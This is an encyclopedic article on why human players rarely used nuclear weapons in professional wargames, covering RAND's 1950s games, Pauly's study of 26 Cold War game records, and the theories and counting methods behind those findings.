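# Human reluctance to use nuclear weapons in professional wargames

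## What professional wargames are and what theories of nuclear use predict

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict and face consequences set by rules or referees. The modern form began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for representing battlefield manoeuvres. Other armed forces copied it to train officers and test plans. During the Cold War, officials and researchers also began to play out crises between nuclear powers, because no war between two such powers has ever gone nuclear, leaving no real cases to study. In many of these games, the players avoid using nuclear weapons even when the scenario gives them a military reason to do so. These results have drawn new interest because, as Panda and Reddie (2026) discuss in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, researchers now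 run AI language models through simulated nuclear crises, and judging whether the models escalate too readily requires some account of what people do.

Definitions of a wargame differ in detail, but most centre on the players' decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) rejects an older NATO definition, the simulation of a military operation using rules and data, because it leaves out those decisions. It defines a wargame instead as a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions shape each other. NATO's handbook for its own wargamers describes people making decisions and responding to the consequences, which is close to the wording of Peter Perla, an American wargaming expert quoted by GIDS (2021), a German defence institute. Writing for political scientists, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider list four features of a wargame, which Rachel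 Tecott repeats in a review: human players, immersion in a scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. A wargame is "professional" mostly because a sponsor brings a problem and the players know something about the roles they fill.

### One move, from briefing to debrief

*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games about European crises in enough detail to follow a single move. Averch and Lavin wrote it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. A Blue team played the United States and a Red team played the Soviet Union. A third group, Control, supplied the opening situation, managed the calendar and played every other country. Practitioners often call such a group the white cell. The players could keep to diplomacy, fight a limited war with conventional or tactical nuclear weapons, or go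 to general war. Tactical nuclear weapons are those meant for targets in the region of the fighting.

In the game set on the central front, the teams met on five successive mornings. Control began each morning by giving both teams a description of the current state of the crisis. The teams discussed it separately, and each captain had to get a single decision from the group, usually by a vote. A member of Control sat in and wrote down the arguments, in particular the views that lost. Benjamin Harris, a convener of MIT's wargaming group, calls this arrangement a "structured-unstructured environment", in which the game's structure limits the moves but teammates can talk freely.

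Each team then sent Control a written plan covering as much game time as Control had asked for. The plan could contain troop movements, economic measures, covert action, or a leak meant for the other side to notice. It could also include a message to the adversary, which Control read first and could refuse to deliver. Control then compared the two plans, ruled on what would have happened, and set the date and situation for the next move. Players disliked being tied to a plan when the calendar jumped far ahead, because a real government would have revised it as news came in. For a later game, on Europe's southern flank, RAND had the teams meet on alternate mornings over two weeks so that each could respond to the other's last plan.

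Control's rulings can prolong a crisis that the players are ready to end. In that southern game, Control told Blue that an important third country had not replied to a diplomatic note, and told Red that the same country was wavering in its loyalties. Red then signalled that it would accept Blue's terms, but Control changed the third country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. Readers of game records have to allow for such decisions before attributing an outcome, peaceful or violent, to the players.

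After the last move, players explain in a debrief what they did and why. Panda and Reddie consider the debrief essential to analysis, especially for games that run only once or twice, where the players' reasoning is more useful than the result alone.

### Four kinds of game

NATO observes that most attempts to classify wargames actually classify how outcomes are decided. In free adjudication, a referee decides outcomes by professional judgement, while rigid adjudication uses rules and tables fixed in advance. Many games combine the two by letting the referee overrule the tables. Who plays and how often the organisers run the same game also matter for the evidence on nuclear use.

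| Kind of game | Who plays | Who decides outcomes | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-play political-military game | Officials, officers and specialists in teams that act as governments | Control team, mainly by judgement | Usually once per scenario |
| Tabletop exercise | Experts in a guided discussion | Facilitator or group consensus, few formal rules | Usually once |
| Map-based operational game | Planners and analysts who command forces on a map | Rules and combat tables, often with a referee | Often several times, with changed assumptions |
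| Experimental wargame | Anyone from students to senior professionals | Fixed rules, or no ruling at all | Many times under the same conditions |

The line between wargames and other exercises is loose. The Naval Postgraduate School's glossary describes a tabletop exercise as a discussion-based event, and whether it is also a wargame depends on whether the players face consequences for their choices. The UK Ministry of Defence insists on that condition because experts can talk through a scenario without facing an opponent or living with their earlier choices. Participants in such a discussion face few consequences if they choose restraint.

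Operational games simulate the fighting itself. They track units and losses, so a military reason to use nuclear weapons can arise during play instead of coming from the briefing. On 2 August 1990, when Iraq's attack began the first Gulf War, the US Joint Staff asked the board-game designer Mark Herman for a game of the conflict. He had one running by three that afternoon, adapted from a commercial title. The Republic of Agora (2024) carries the report on a series of operational games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The games were used to study what creates the greatest pressure to use nuclear weapons and what happens if someone uses them.

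Experimental wargames are designed to be repeated under the same conditions. NATO tells its staff that wargames are not reproducible, because people never decide the same way twice, and that by themselves they seldom yield meaningful numbers. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya et al., 2022) accepts this criticism of ordinary games, because a control team that improvises its rulings cannot recreate the same conditions for the next group and may introduce its own biases. It proposes that researchers fix the scenario and rules, randomly assign players to versions that differ in one feature, and run the game many times. People still vary, but with enough repetitions researchers can measure the variation. The paper's game, SIGNAL, which thousands of people have played, puts three fictional countries on a hexagonal map and gives each action a defined cost and effect.

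Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, went further and removed the opponent. Teams of four to six people act as a national cabinet and fill in a response plan for each of two scenarios, but never receive a ruling. This makes the plans directly comparable, but no team faces retaliation. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in SIGNAL, which lacks battlefield realism and does not involve working policymakers. The designs that most resemble real cabinet deliberations are therefore the worst for estimating rates of nuclear use, so both kinds are useful.

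### Why a player might fire

Three lines of theory predict nuclear use, each under its own conditions.

The best known theory is that a government may strike first because it fears losing its forces to an enemy first strike. Suppose it expects losses of *F* if it strikes first and *S* if the enemy does, and puts the chance of an enemy strike at *p*. If it loses nothing when neither side strikes, its expected loss from waiting is *pS*, so striking first reduces its expected losses once *p* exceeds *F/S*. If *F* is 20 million dead and *S* is 100 million, the threshold is 20 per cent. Each side also knows that the other can make this calculation, which raises *p*. If both arsenals can survive an attack and retaliate, *F* and *S* are nearly equal and almost no level of fear justifies going first. The theory therefore applies to vulnerable weapons and vulnerable command systems. Schneider and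 colleagues add that fear can also lead to nuclear use indirectly, because a frightened government may put forces on alert, give lower commanders launch authority or automate the launch. These steps reduce the pressure to pre-empt but make an accident more likely.

A second line of theory concerns the side that is losing a conventional war. Its leaders may expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, if they are defeated. A nuclear strike can then look like a reasonable gamble, because it might shock the enemy into a ceasefire. Let *D*, *T* and *N* measure how bad defeat, a stalemate and a failed strike would be for the leader. A strike is the better choice if its chance of success is greater than (*N* − *D*)/(*N* − *T*). When defeat would already take nearly everything from the leader, *N* is only slightly larger than *D*, so even a small chance of success is enough. The theory predicts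 that the weaker side would use nuclear weapons late, and probably on a small scale at first, because the aim is to stop the war.

The remaining motive for using nuclear weapons is advantage. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, arranged the possible actions in a conflict as an escalation ladder, a ranked list that runs from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. A side that expects to do better on a higher rung has a reason to climb. The nuclear threshold, the line between a conflict without nuclear explosions and one with them, is then one more step, though an unusually large one. A side that isn't stronger may also climb if it thinks the other will back down first. Thomas Schelling, another strategist of the period, called this kind of contest a competition in risk taking. Lytwyn's *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* presents his idea and Kahn's ladder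 as products of the same debates.

Players also debated how to escalate. No issue divided the Blue teams in Averch and Lavin's games more, though neither side's argument ruled out crossing the nuclear threshold. Some players wanted to take the smallest possible step at each point. They argued that this would signal intent at a low level of violence, keep later options open, disturb the adversary's interests least and leave more chances to back down. Their opponents replied that small steps form a pattern, which Red could predict and, being stronger locally, match. On this view, Blue had to jump several rungs of the escalation ladder so that Red could no longer calculate the risk.

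Confidence can have the same effect as superiority. Schneider and colleagues review theories in which leaders who are wrongly certain that they hold a decisive tool may attempt counterforce (attacks to destroy or disable the other side's nuclear weapons) and so cause the nuclear war they hoped to prevent.

### Why a player might hold back

The theory of deterrence by retaliation predicts that even a player who cares only about national survival will not use nuclear weapons, because a nuclear attack would bring one in return. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of early RAND games, cites the theorists Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour for the point that acting on a nuclear threat brings about every actor's worst outcome, and infers that players guided by deterrence would show restraint whatever the format of the game. The theory of pre-emption applies the same self-interested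 reasoning to forces that would not survive a first strike, so which prediction applies depends on whether the forces in the scenario would survive.

The nuclear taboo is a proposed moral norm that makes using nuclear weapons unthinkable, whatever the military value. The scholar Nina Tannenwald is the best-known exponent of the idea. Distinguishing the taboo from deterrence requires a case where retaliation is unlikely, such as a war against a state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Deterrence gives little reason for restraint in such a war, but the taboo gives the same reason as in any other.

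Other explanations lie between the two. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button*, Pauly (2018) tested deterrence and ethics alongside practicality (the weapons serve no tactical need), precedent (a first use would break a long tradition) and reputation. He found that players in Cold War games spoke far more about consequences than about morality. Schneider and colleagues describe another possibility, that uncertainty makes governments cautious. A government that suspects an enemy has hacked its command system may doubt that its missiles will launch and therefore avoid a nuclear confrontation. The theory of pre-emption predicts that the same government would use its weapons sooner.

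The common remark that players escalate less than theory predicts is true only of the theories of pre-emption, desperate gambles and advantage. Deterrence and the nuclear taboo both predict the restraint players showed. The remark sounds more striking than it should partly because people read one-sided accounts of nuclear risk. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American defence think tank, complained that reporters, academics and officials often list the reasons a war might go nuclear and omit the reasons for caution.

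A game in which no one uses nuclear weapons is weak evidence against the theories that predict use, unless the scenario created the conditions those theories require. Ludvik (2019) made this objection to Pauly's study in *Article Review 120*. The study's appendix describes one game only as a "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, in which NATO did not intervene, nobody would have expected nuclear use. A game can fairly test whether the losing side would gamble on nuclear weapons only if a player is losing, and testing pre-emption requires a player whose forces are at risk.

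### What to count

Nuclear use here means firing a nuclear weapon in the game, not making a threat or sending a signal. Studies report it per game, per team or per decision, and the three rates can differ widely for the same play. For example, ten games with two teams each and ten moves per team contain 200 decisions. If both sides fire once in three of the games, the rate is 30 per cent of games, 30 per cent of teams and 3 per cent of decisions. If only one side fires once in each of those three games, the rate per game stays at 30 per cent, but the rates per team and per decision fall to 15 and 1.5 per cent.

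The share of games that go nuclear also depends on their length. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 10 per cent of games with five decisions would go nuclear, and about 33 per cent of games with twenty. Real decisions are not independent, since a nuclear strike changes what the other side does next, but longer games still give players more occasions to use nuclear weapons. In a design without an opponent, like that of Schneider and colleagues, each game has only one team, so the rate per game equals the rate per team. Their figures cannot be compared directly with a rate from two-sided games.

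Studies need to record steps short of nuclear use separately. A nuclear alert, for example, is an order that makes nuclear forces readier to fire without firing them. It may be a precaution, a warning to the enemy or the start of a counterforce attack, so a study that counts alerts as nuclear use will report far more escalation than one that doesn't. Letchford and colleagues suggest classifying each round by what players do in it, for instance as conventional conflict or nuclear attack, so that analysts can see what happened just before players crossed the nuclear threshold and whether they later de-escalated. Nuclear use also varies in scale, but a per-game rate counts each game with nuclear use once, whatever the scale. The Republic of Agora contrasts a single high-altitude burst, set off for its electromagnetic pulse and followed by a ceasefire, with the mutual destruction of cities.

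## Two RAND games of the 1950s with opposite outcomes

In the mid-1950s two divisions of the RAND Corporation each built a game about the conflict with the Soviet Union, and both called it the "Cold War Game". Players in the mathematicians' version used nuclear weapons several times, while players in the social scientists' version never did. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, the political scientist John Emery reconstructs the two games from RAND's archive and argues that the social scientists held back because their game was realistic enough to engage their emotions and moral judgement. Although the players worked for the same organisation in the same years, the games differed in many other ways, including rules that directly affected whether a nuclear attack made sense.

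### The mathematicians' game

Olaf Helmer, Alexander Mood and their colleagues in the mathematics division wanted a device for testing real Cold War strategies. Helmer reasoned that if one player followed a prescribed American strategy and the others reacted much as foreign governments would, the outcome should predict the consequences of that strategy. The game had to be repeatable, with fixed rules and a limited set of quantities to manipulate. Robert Specht, another RAND mathematician, pointed out that the more repeatable the game was, the less it resembled the world. Helmer accepted the simplification. He wanted political experts to help build the model and supply its data, but not to use intuition once play began, and he compared the human player to an "analogue computer" that receives stimuli and returns decisions.

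The game took two weeks. Each player represented a centre of power, and together the players ran nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, take control of countries and acquire foreign bases. They could also use underground organisations to sabotage an enemy's forces, start strikes or overthrow a government, and they could fight conventional or atomic wars. Each player could see as much of the other boards as the room allowed. Staff at the laboratory that hosted the game objected that it was "just a game" because referees could not control what each player knew.

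The rules set the effects of a hydrogen-bomb attack as fixed percentages of what the target country had:

| Level | When it applied | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year, or the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | Otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | All cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The target also had to put 25 per cent of its effective population into emergency service the following year. If it suffered more than one attack in a year, only the largest losses counted. The surviving papers do not explain Level 3, which was presumably a heavier kind of attack.

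Emery describes two occasions on which players used nuclear weapons. In an early trial, the United States and the Soviet Union began by attacking each other with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied both. The final round started from the present, ran for about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out. The account of the early trial comes from the minutes of a May 1954 meeting at which Helmer was still discussing what such a game might be for, so the trial was probably a simpler prototype of the nineteen-country game. Emery does not say how many rounds the mathematicians played in total, so their rate of nuclear use cannot be calculated.

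The players' reasons are also unknown. RAND recorded the full two weeks of play, but Emery found that it no longer had a machine to play the 1954 recordings. He acknowledges that the players may not have taken the game seriously or may have been testing its limits. His own explanation is that they had little sense of the horror of a nuclear attack because the game was so abstract and the losses were known in advance.

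Colleagues criticised the game's lack of realism. The only political scientist among the players complained that it allowed no real political action. Helmer conceded that this would be "devastating if justified", but pointed to the threats, bribes, intrigues and subversion during play. The social scientists rejected the underlying political model as unrealistic, but Helmer thought this was beside the point because he had never aimed for realism in detail. They also argued that the mathematicians had hidden human judgement in the choice of variables rather than removed it. For the loss table, for example, someone had to decide that a hydrogen bomb would destroy half of a country's capital and not all of it.

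### The social scientists' game

The main designers of the rival game were Hans Speier, a German exile who headed the social science division, and his colleague Herbert Goldhamer. Speier had worked for several wartime agencies and Goldhamer had taken part in the Korean War armistice talks, so both had seen how governments reach decisions. *The Night Watchman* (Bessner, 2013), a study of Speier's career, reports that Speier found game theory useful but thought its conclusions "nonsense" when taken alone. He and Goldhamer wanted analysts to experience the difficulties politicians face over nuclear weapons. They hoped the analysts could then advise the United States on how to achieve its objectives without a nuclear war.

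The division played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted a few days each and served mostly to work out the design. In the summer of 1955, a dozen RAND staff members spent about half their time on the game for four weeks. Three senior Foreign Service officers from the State Department joined the April 1956 round, and all 13 team members worked on it nearly full time. One team played the United States, another the Soviet Union and a third Western Europe. The players were specialists who relied on what they knew of a country's politics and history. Economists and physicists, including Herman Kahn, were available to answer questions outside the players' expertise.

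Teams submitted each move to the referees in writing, with a date and instructions about which other players should learn of it. The referees checked whether the government could plausibly make the move, given its legal limits, past decisions and weapons. The team could argue for the move, but had to amend or withdraw it if the referees still found it infeasible. The referees could then leak the move to an opponent in full, in part or in a false version. A separate "Nature" committee introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines, popular unrest, new technologies and the deaths of important people. The referees could also return the game to an earlier point and try a different continuation.

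No team used nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds. In April 1956 the Soviet team kept modernising its forces but divided NATO by adopting a "peaceful" foreign policy and avoiding dramatic provocations. The European governments were reluctant to spend heavily on defence until they were convinced that the weapons and tactics made sense, and the players became more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. The French team's unstable commitments exasperated the Americans, as those of real French governments often did. The players' caution about using nuclear weapons evidently did not rule out sharing them, since the allies discussed the conditions on which the United States might do so with Europe.

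W. P. Davison, a RAND colleague, wrote in 1958 that the players had felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". Players who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom, and had criticised Western leaders as timid, usually became just as cautious when they had to make the decisions themselves. Davison added that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), Goldhamer and Speier also valued the game for its educational effect, and for testing strategies and identifying problems for research.

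These accounts come from people with a stake in the method, since Goldhamer and Speier had designed the game and Davison later directed a similar one. The accounts also describe caution in general, and Emery quotes no player who considered a nuclear strike during the four rounds and decided against it.

### Did realism make the difference?

Emery found no explicit moral argument in the records of either game. He attributes this to the language of nuclear strategy, which the scholar Carol Cohn studied in the 1980s and called "technostrategic". It relied on abstraction and euphemism, and experts who used it regarded talk of human suffering as emotional and unprofessional. Players might have had moral reasons they never voiced, so Emery looks for evidence of them in the games' outcomes.

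Emery argues that if self-interest and fear of retaliation were enough to explain restraint, both groups should have shown it. Only the social scientists did, and he thinks the reason was the realism of their game. Each player represented a particular government with difficult allies and uncertain information, and so felt the weight of the decisions. Emery draws on Aristotle's view that moral judgement depends on the details of a case and cannot be deduced from general rules, and on David Hume's view that it depends on sympathy with other people. In Emery's account, the mathematicians' game gave players little detail to judge by and little to prompt sympathy.

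The assumption that retaliation should have deterred both groups equally is doubtful. In the mathematicians' game, a country that struck before being hit could destroy 30 per cent of the enemy's population under Level 1, but one that hit back in the same year came under Level 2 and could destroy only 15 per cent. By the *F/S* test for pre-emption, striking first is the better choice once the chance of an enemy strike exceeds 50 per cent (15/30) for a player who cares about population, or 60 per cent (30/50) for one who cares about capital. The rules therefore sometimes gave a frightened player a reason to go first, although the advantage was limited because the victim could wait until the next year and strike back at full strength, and because the order of attacks made no difference at Level 3.

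The rules also made nuclear war survivable. After the heaviest single attack, a country still had 60 per cent of its population, 40 per cent of its capital and 70 per cent of its forces, and the players knew this in advance. Deterrence is much weaker under those conditions than in a game where players expect a nuclear war to destroy their countries. The mathematicians may simply have responded to the rules, although this doesn't explain the opening exchange in the early trial, which left both superpowers under occupation. Those players may have been experimenting, or they may have miscalculated.

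The social scientists' restraint also has simpler explanations. In the April 1956 round, the Soviet team's peaceful policy meant that nobody was losing a war or feared an imminent attack, so even the theories that predict nuclear use would not have predicted it there. The designers also let the American team choose whatever strategy it thought best, but told the other teams to do what they believed their governments would do. The Soviet team's restraint was therefore partly a forecast of Soviet behaviour, and is weak evidence of whether the players themselves would have been willing to use nuclear weapons.

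Referees could have blocked a reckless attack in any case. Bessner writes that players had to justify each move in writing from their expert knowledge, and that this kept them from making "outrageous decisions". The rules that Emery reproduces required a written justification only when a referee asked for one. Either way, a player who wanted to open with hydrogen bombs would have had to persuade the referees that a real government might do the same. The mathematicians' rules permitted such an attack and specified its results.

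Emery concedes that self-interest is "equally, if not more, plausible" than ethics as a reason for restraint. His case for moral judgement therefore depends on the contrast between the two games, and that contrast has other possible causes. He also suggests the social scientists worried that escalating in the game might encourage real escalation. If so, part of their restraint came from a motive that exists only in games.

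The link between realism and emotion is also uncertain. Emery himself recounts the case of Jim Lipp, a RAND analyst who estimated that using a hydrogen bomb in Europe would kill nearly two million people even in the best circumstances. The thought almost made Lipp vomit, and he asked to leave the project. He was doing an abstract calculation, with no role to play and no scenario. In *Command and Control*, a Real Life essay on RAND's gaming, Jeremy Antley argues that even cardboard pieces and combat tables could make players feel the gravity of a decision, and reports that Specht called playing wargames "traumatic". These examples suggest that abstract exercises can stir strong feeling, though neither shows that such feeling leads to restraint.

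Later work at RAND gives more support to an explanation based on rules. Averch and Lavin found that structural differences among their three crisis games sometimes "dictate the pace of escalation". All three were free-play games, and Helmer took part in at least one, so a contrast between free play and rigid rules cannot explain those differences. Averch and Lavin also doubted that any game could reproduce the emotional environment of a real crisis.

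The social scientists' four games without nuclear use are too few to establish a low rate of use, even for their own format. If 30 per cent of such games involved nuclear use, four in a row would pass without it about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). At a rate of 50 per cent, this would happen about one time in sixteen. These figures treat the games as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence because some of the same people played in several of them.

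The two games show that people who worked on nuclear questions at the same institution were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons in one kind of game than in another. To find out whether realism was the reason, researchers would have to give comparable groups the same scenario, powers and losses, and vary only how vividly the game presented them. The two RAND divisions did not plan such a comparison, since each was trying to show the value of its own method. RAND's analysts eventually decided that the social scientists' game took too much time away from other work, but MIT and the Pentagon adopted its format for their own games with officials.

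## Records of Cold War games played by American officials

After RAND's experiments, the Pentagon and MIT ran many political-military games, and much of the paperwork survives. Pauly studied the records of 26 games played between 1958 and 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in two of them, both times against an opponent that also had nuclear weapons.

These records are the best evidence that others shared the caution of RAND's social scientists. They also include the reasons players gave, which RAND's records mostly lack. Ludvik accepted the main conclusions of Pauly's study but doubted some of the scenarios and found many of the labels Pauly gave to players' statements debatable.

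### Who played, and why the records survive

Governments seldom release records of real deliberations about nuclear weapons. They release game files more readily because the decisions in them are hypothetical. Pauly explains in his online appendix that officials withhold real data in the files, such as a weapons system's capabilities, but release the players' arguments and choices. The files also record the players' extensive debriefs.

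Some of these players also handled real crises. Ludvik mentions McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who took part in games and in crises where nuclear use was possible. Ludvik considers the players' seniority the main advantage of this evidence over opinion surveys.

Some of the players were not officials. Pauly's collection includes games from MIT's Center for International Studies, where Lincoln Bloomfield and his colleagues ran nine between 1958 and 1964. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) counts 148 players in those nine games, of whom 69 worked for the government. Of these, 38 came from the Defense Department and the armed services, 18 from the State Department, 12 from the intelligence, arms control and information agencies, and one from the president's staff. Another 57 were academics,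 including nine students. The remaining 22 came from private life and included a lawyer, foundation officials and a clergyman.

Even fewer people were in a position to order an American nuclear attack. Barringer and Whaley count 167 team assignments across the nine games. The US team had 47 of these, or about five per game, and Control had 45. In a group as small as the US team, one persuasive member could decide whether the game counts as a case of nuclear use or restraint.

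Barringer and Whaley also asked the players about their own behaviour, and 82 of the 148 took part in the study. Of the 79 who answered a question about aggression, 25 said they had acted more aggressively than they would have expected to, 10 said less, and 44 saw no difference. The answers about taking risks were almost the same. These results fit poorly with RAND's report that bold people became cautious once they had to make the decisions. If the MIT players judged themselves correctly, the artificial setting made them slightly bolder on balance, which makes their restraint with nuclear weapons more impressive. But some were recalling games played up to six years earlier, and some had played the Soviet Union or another adversary, a role that may have encouraged aggression.

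The survey also adds to the doubts about Control's influence on outcomes. When Barringer and Whaley asked what had been unreal about the games, by far the most common complaint, made by 38 of 74 respondents, was about how Control had guided events, including its handling of time.

### Schelling's Berlin games

The games closest to real events were about Berlin. Thomas Schelling developed them at the request of Walt Rostow, the deputy national security adviser. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August 1961. According to the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, officials played a game about the crisis at Camp David that September. At the end of October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border in Berlin.

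Players were rehearsing a confrontation that might come within weeks. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on Soviet affairs at the State Department, later recalled that American planners had focused on the danger of a new blockade of Berlin and had not seriously prepared for a wall. Games can help planners catch such oversights. The MIT players rated gaming highest as a policy tool for discovering unanticipated options (4.2 out of 6), but gave it only 3.4 for working out how other countries would react to American moves.

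Schelling's games strongly impressed the people who took part. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide, remarked that the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". Pauly quotes this remark to support using games as evidence, and Ludvik finds it persuasive. The remark is good evidence that the games resembled a real crisis in some ways, but weaker evidence that people make the same choices in both, since McNaughton was not comparing particular decisions.

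*Living in the Question?* (Gould, 2003) allows a comparison with the real Berlin crisis. It reproduces a 1988 discussion at Harvard between American participants and Fyodor Burlatsky, who had worked in the Communist Party's central offices and travelled abroad with Khrushchev. Burlatsky said that 98 or 99 per cent of the Soviets believed the Americans would not use nuclear weapons to protect Berlin. "Maybe we were wrong," he added. Garthoff replied that this was what had worried Washington. But at a later session, the historian Marc Trachtenberg said he thought Kennedy's new strategy had frightened the Soviets because it suggested that the United States was taking the fighting of a nuclear war more seriously.

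Burlatsky's percentage is a figure of speech, which he gave from memory 27 years after the event. But if he was broadly right, the Soviet government already took for granted the reluctance that appears in the American games. That would have been awkward for the American government, whose defence of Berlin depended partly on a nuclear threat, and it may be one reason officials wanted to study such decisions in private.

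The Pentagon soon made these games routine. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-62 Reflections on the JCS-ISA Cold War Games of 1962* is an official review of that year's games by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of International Security Affairs, where McNaughton worked. It includes a summary of another game about Berlin (EPSILON I-62), a step-by-step reconstruction of the events in Cuba that autumn, and a discussion of the limits of gaming.

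### Did the scenarios call for nuclear weapons?

Two of the 26 games, or about 8 per cent, involved nuclear use. If the games were a random sample of independent games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 25 per cent. They were not a random sample, because Pauly could only use surviving files that he was free to read.

It is also odd that both cases of nuclear use were against opponents with nuclear weapons, since fear of retaliation should restrain players most against such opponents. Two cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. One possible explanation is that a war with a nuclear power puts more at stake and can make players fear being struck first, while the United States could expect to deal with weaker opponents by conventional means. If so, players refrained from nuclear use against non-nuclear opponents more because of American conventional strength than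 because of any scruple.

Ludvik could not tell from Pauly's appendix whether nuclear use was ever likely in the Polish game, POLEX I, but Barringer and Whaley's survey helps. They took crises from the first eight MIT games, asked former players what would probably happen in each, and marked what had happened in play. Their Polish crisis, presumably the one in POLEX I, begins with the death of the Communist leader Gomulka and an armed struggle between the nationalist and Stalinist wings of his party. In the game, American policy did not aim to draw Poland out of the Soviet bloc. Of the 68 people who answered, 63 thought a direct clash between Soviet and American power unlikely, as did all six who had played that game. Ludvik's suspicion seems to have been right. Hardly anyone would have expected nuclear use in this scenario, so its absence tells us very little about players' reluctance to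 use nuclear weapons.

The survey gives similar details of other crises from the series:

| Crisis | What happened in the game | Players of that game who later expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Power struggle in Poland | The United States did not try to draw Poland out of the Soviet bloc | 3 of 5 |
| Revolt against the Shah of Iran | American and Soviet forces both intervened | 0 of 8 |
| Chinese-backed subversion in Burma | China and the Soviet Union drew together for a time | 6 of 14 |
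| Civil war in Angola | The conflict set off a chain reaction across Africa | 8 of 8 |
| War between Israel and Egypt | The United States acted for Israel while seeking a UN settlement | 5 of 7 |
| North Vietnamese invasion of the South, followed by Chinese intervention | The United States and China fought a major confrontation | 7 of 8 |

Only the Iranian and Vietnamese games clearly pitted American forces against those of another major power. The games set in Angola and Burma seem like poor tests of when players would use nuclear weapons. If half of Pauly's 26 games were similarly poor tests, the rate of nuclear use in the rest would be two in 13, or 15 per cent. Finding the real rate would require going back to each scenario and judging what military pressure the players were under.

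In the Iranian game, both superpowers sent forces into Iran, but none of the eight players who later answered the question thought this a likely result of a revolt like the one in the game. They evidently did not regard their own game as a forecast, which is a reason to be cautious about treating games that ended peacefully as forecasts too.

At least one record counters Ludvik's objection. DETEX was a series of three MIT games on deterrence, part of a programme sponsored by the US Navy's test station at China Lake. The scenario gave players a reason to use nuclear weapons, and the designers deliberately weakened the main reason not to. According to the record in Pauly's appendix, they had tried to "maximize the attractiveness and minimize the risk of employing small tactical weapons". The American players still did not use them, because they could not see how nuclear bombing would deter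 further attack. By the logic of the desperate gamble, these players must either have thought the chance of success very low or not have thought defeat so bad.

One DETEX record therefore counts for more than several games like POLEX I. A simple total of 26 gives each the same weight.

### The reasons players gave

Pauly searched the records for statements that matched his five explanations of restraint. He adapted the method from Nina Tannenwald, who had looked for "taboo talk" in the records of real decisions. Practicality here means that players saw no tactical need for the weapons. One game could contain several reasons. Ludvik gives the totals from the article's two summary tables:

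| Reason | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | 1 | 0 |

Later in the same review, Ludvik mentions only two references to ethics, so that figure may be off by one, which would not change the order.

At least seven of the 26 games contain none of the five reasons. Six games contain one reason each. The other 27 entries come from games with at least two reasons, so they come from at most 13 games, which brings the number of games with any reason to at most 19. Even if both games with nuclear use are among the other seven, there are at least five in which players held back and the records contain no reason that Pauly could classify. The question may never have come up, as one would expect if the crisis was minor, or the note-taker may have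 missed the discussion. The players may also have found the idea so unacceptable that nobody raised it.

Pauly writes that the five reasons can work separately or together, which seems to mean that each could be enough on its own. Ludvik's main theoretical objection is that showing this requires cases where a reason appears alone. In the last column of the table, deterrence appears alone in five games and practicality in one. Reputation, ethics and precedent always appear with other reasons, so they may only strengthen a case against nuclear use that already rests on fear of retaliation or military uselessness.

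The argument is sound but limited, because it assumes that players stated every reason that influenced them. A team that has already agreed that an attack would bring retaliation has little need to discuss whether it would also be wrong. Five games in which players discussed only deterrence show that they considered it a sufficient argument to offer their colleagues, but not that they would have used nuclear weapons if retaliation had been impossible.

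SIGMA I-64, a 1964 Pentagon game about Vietnam, is the only case in which practicality was the sole recorded reason for not using nuclear weapons. The main opponent, North Vietnam, had no nuclear weapons, although its ally the Soviet Union did. This is close to the situation in which deterrence should matter least and a moral norm should be easiest to see, but players mentioned neither. Their recorded objection was that nuclear weapons were not militarily necessary, which might no longer hold in a war where conventional forces were failing.

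Statements are often hard to assign to one category. In EPSILON 72, a player reported that no member of the group, military or civilian, had seen "any real role for nuclear weapons" in the limited fighting they faced. The group also doubted that political leaders would be willing to use the weapons in a larger war. Nobody would assure them that nuclear use would not escalate, or that the United States would still achieve its political aims if it did. The player said the group had "waltzed around this question."

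Pauly coded this passage as deterrence because of the fear of escalation. Ludvik thinks it should also count as practicality because it begins with the claim that the weapons had no role. The remark about political leaders suggests that these players were partly predicting how reluctant their own superiors would be. A military adviser who expects the president to refuse has little reason to recommend a nuclear strike.

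The DETEX passage raises the opposite problem, because Pauly coded it as ambiguous, though a judgement that nuclear bombing would not stop the attack sounds very much like practicality. Ludvik considers about a quarter of all the codings debatable but does not claim they are wrong. Changing these two codings alone could raise practicality from nine games to eleven, close to deterrence at twelve.

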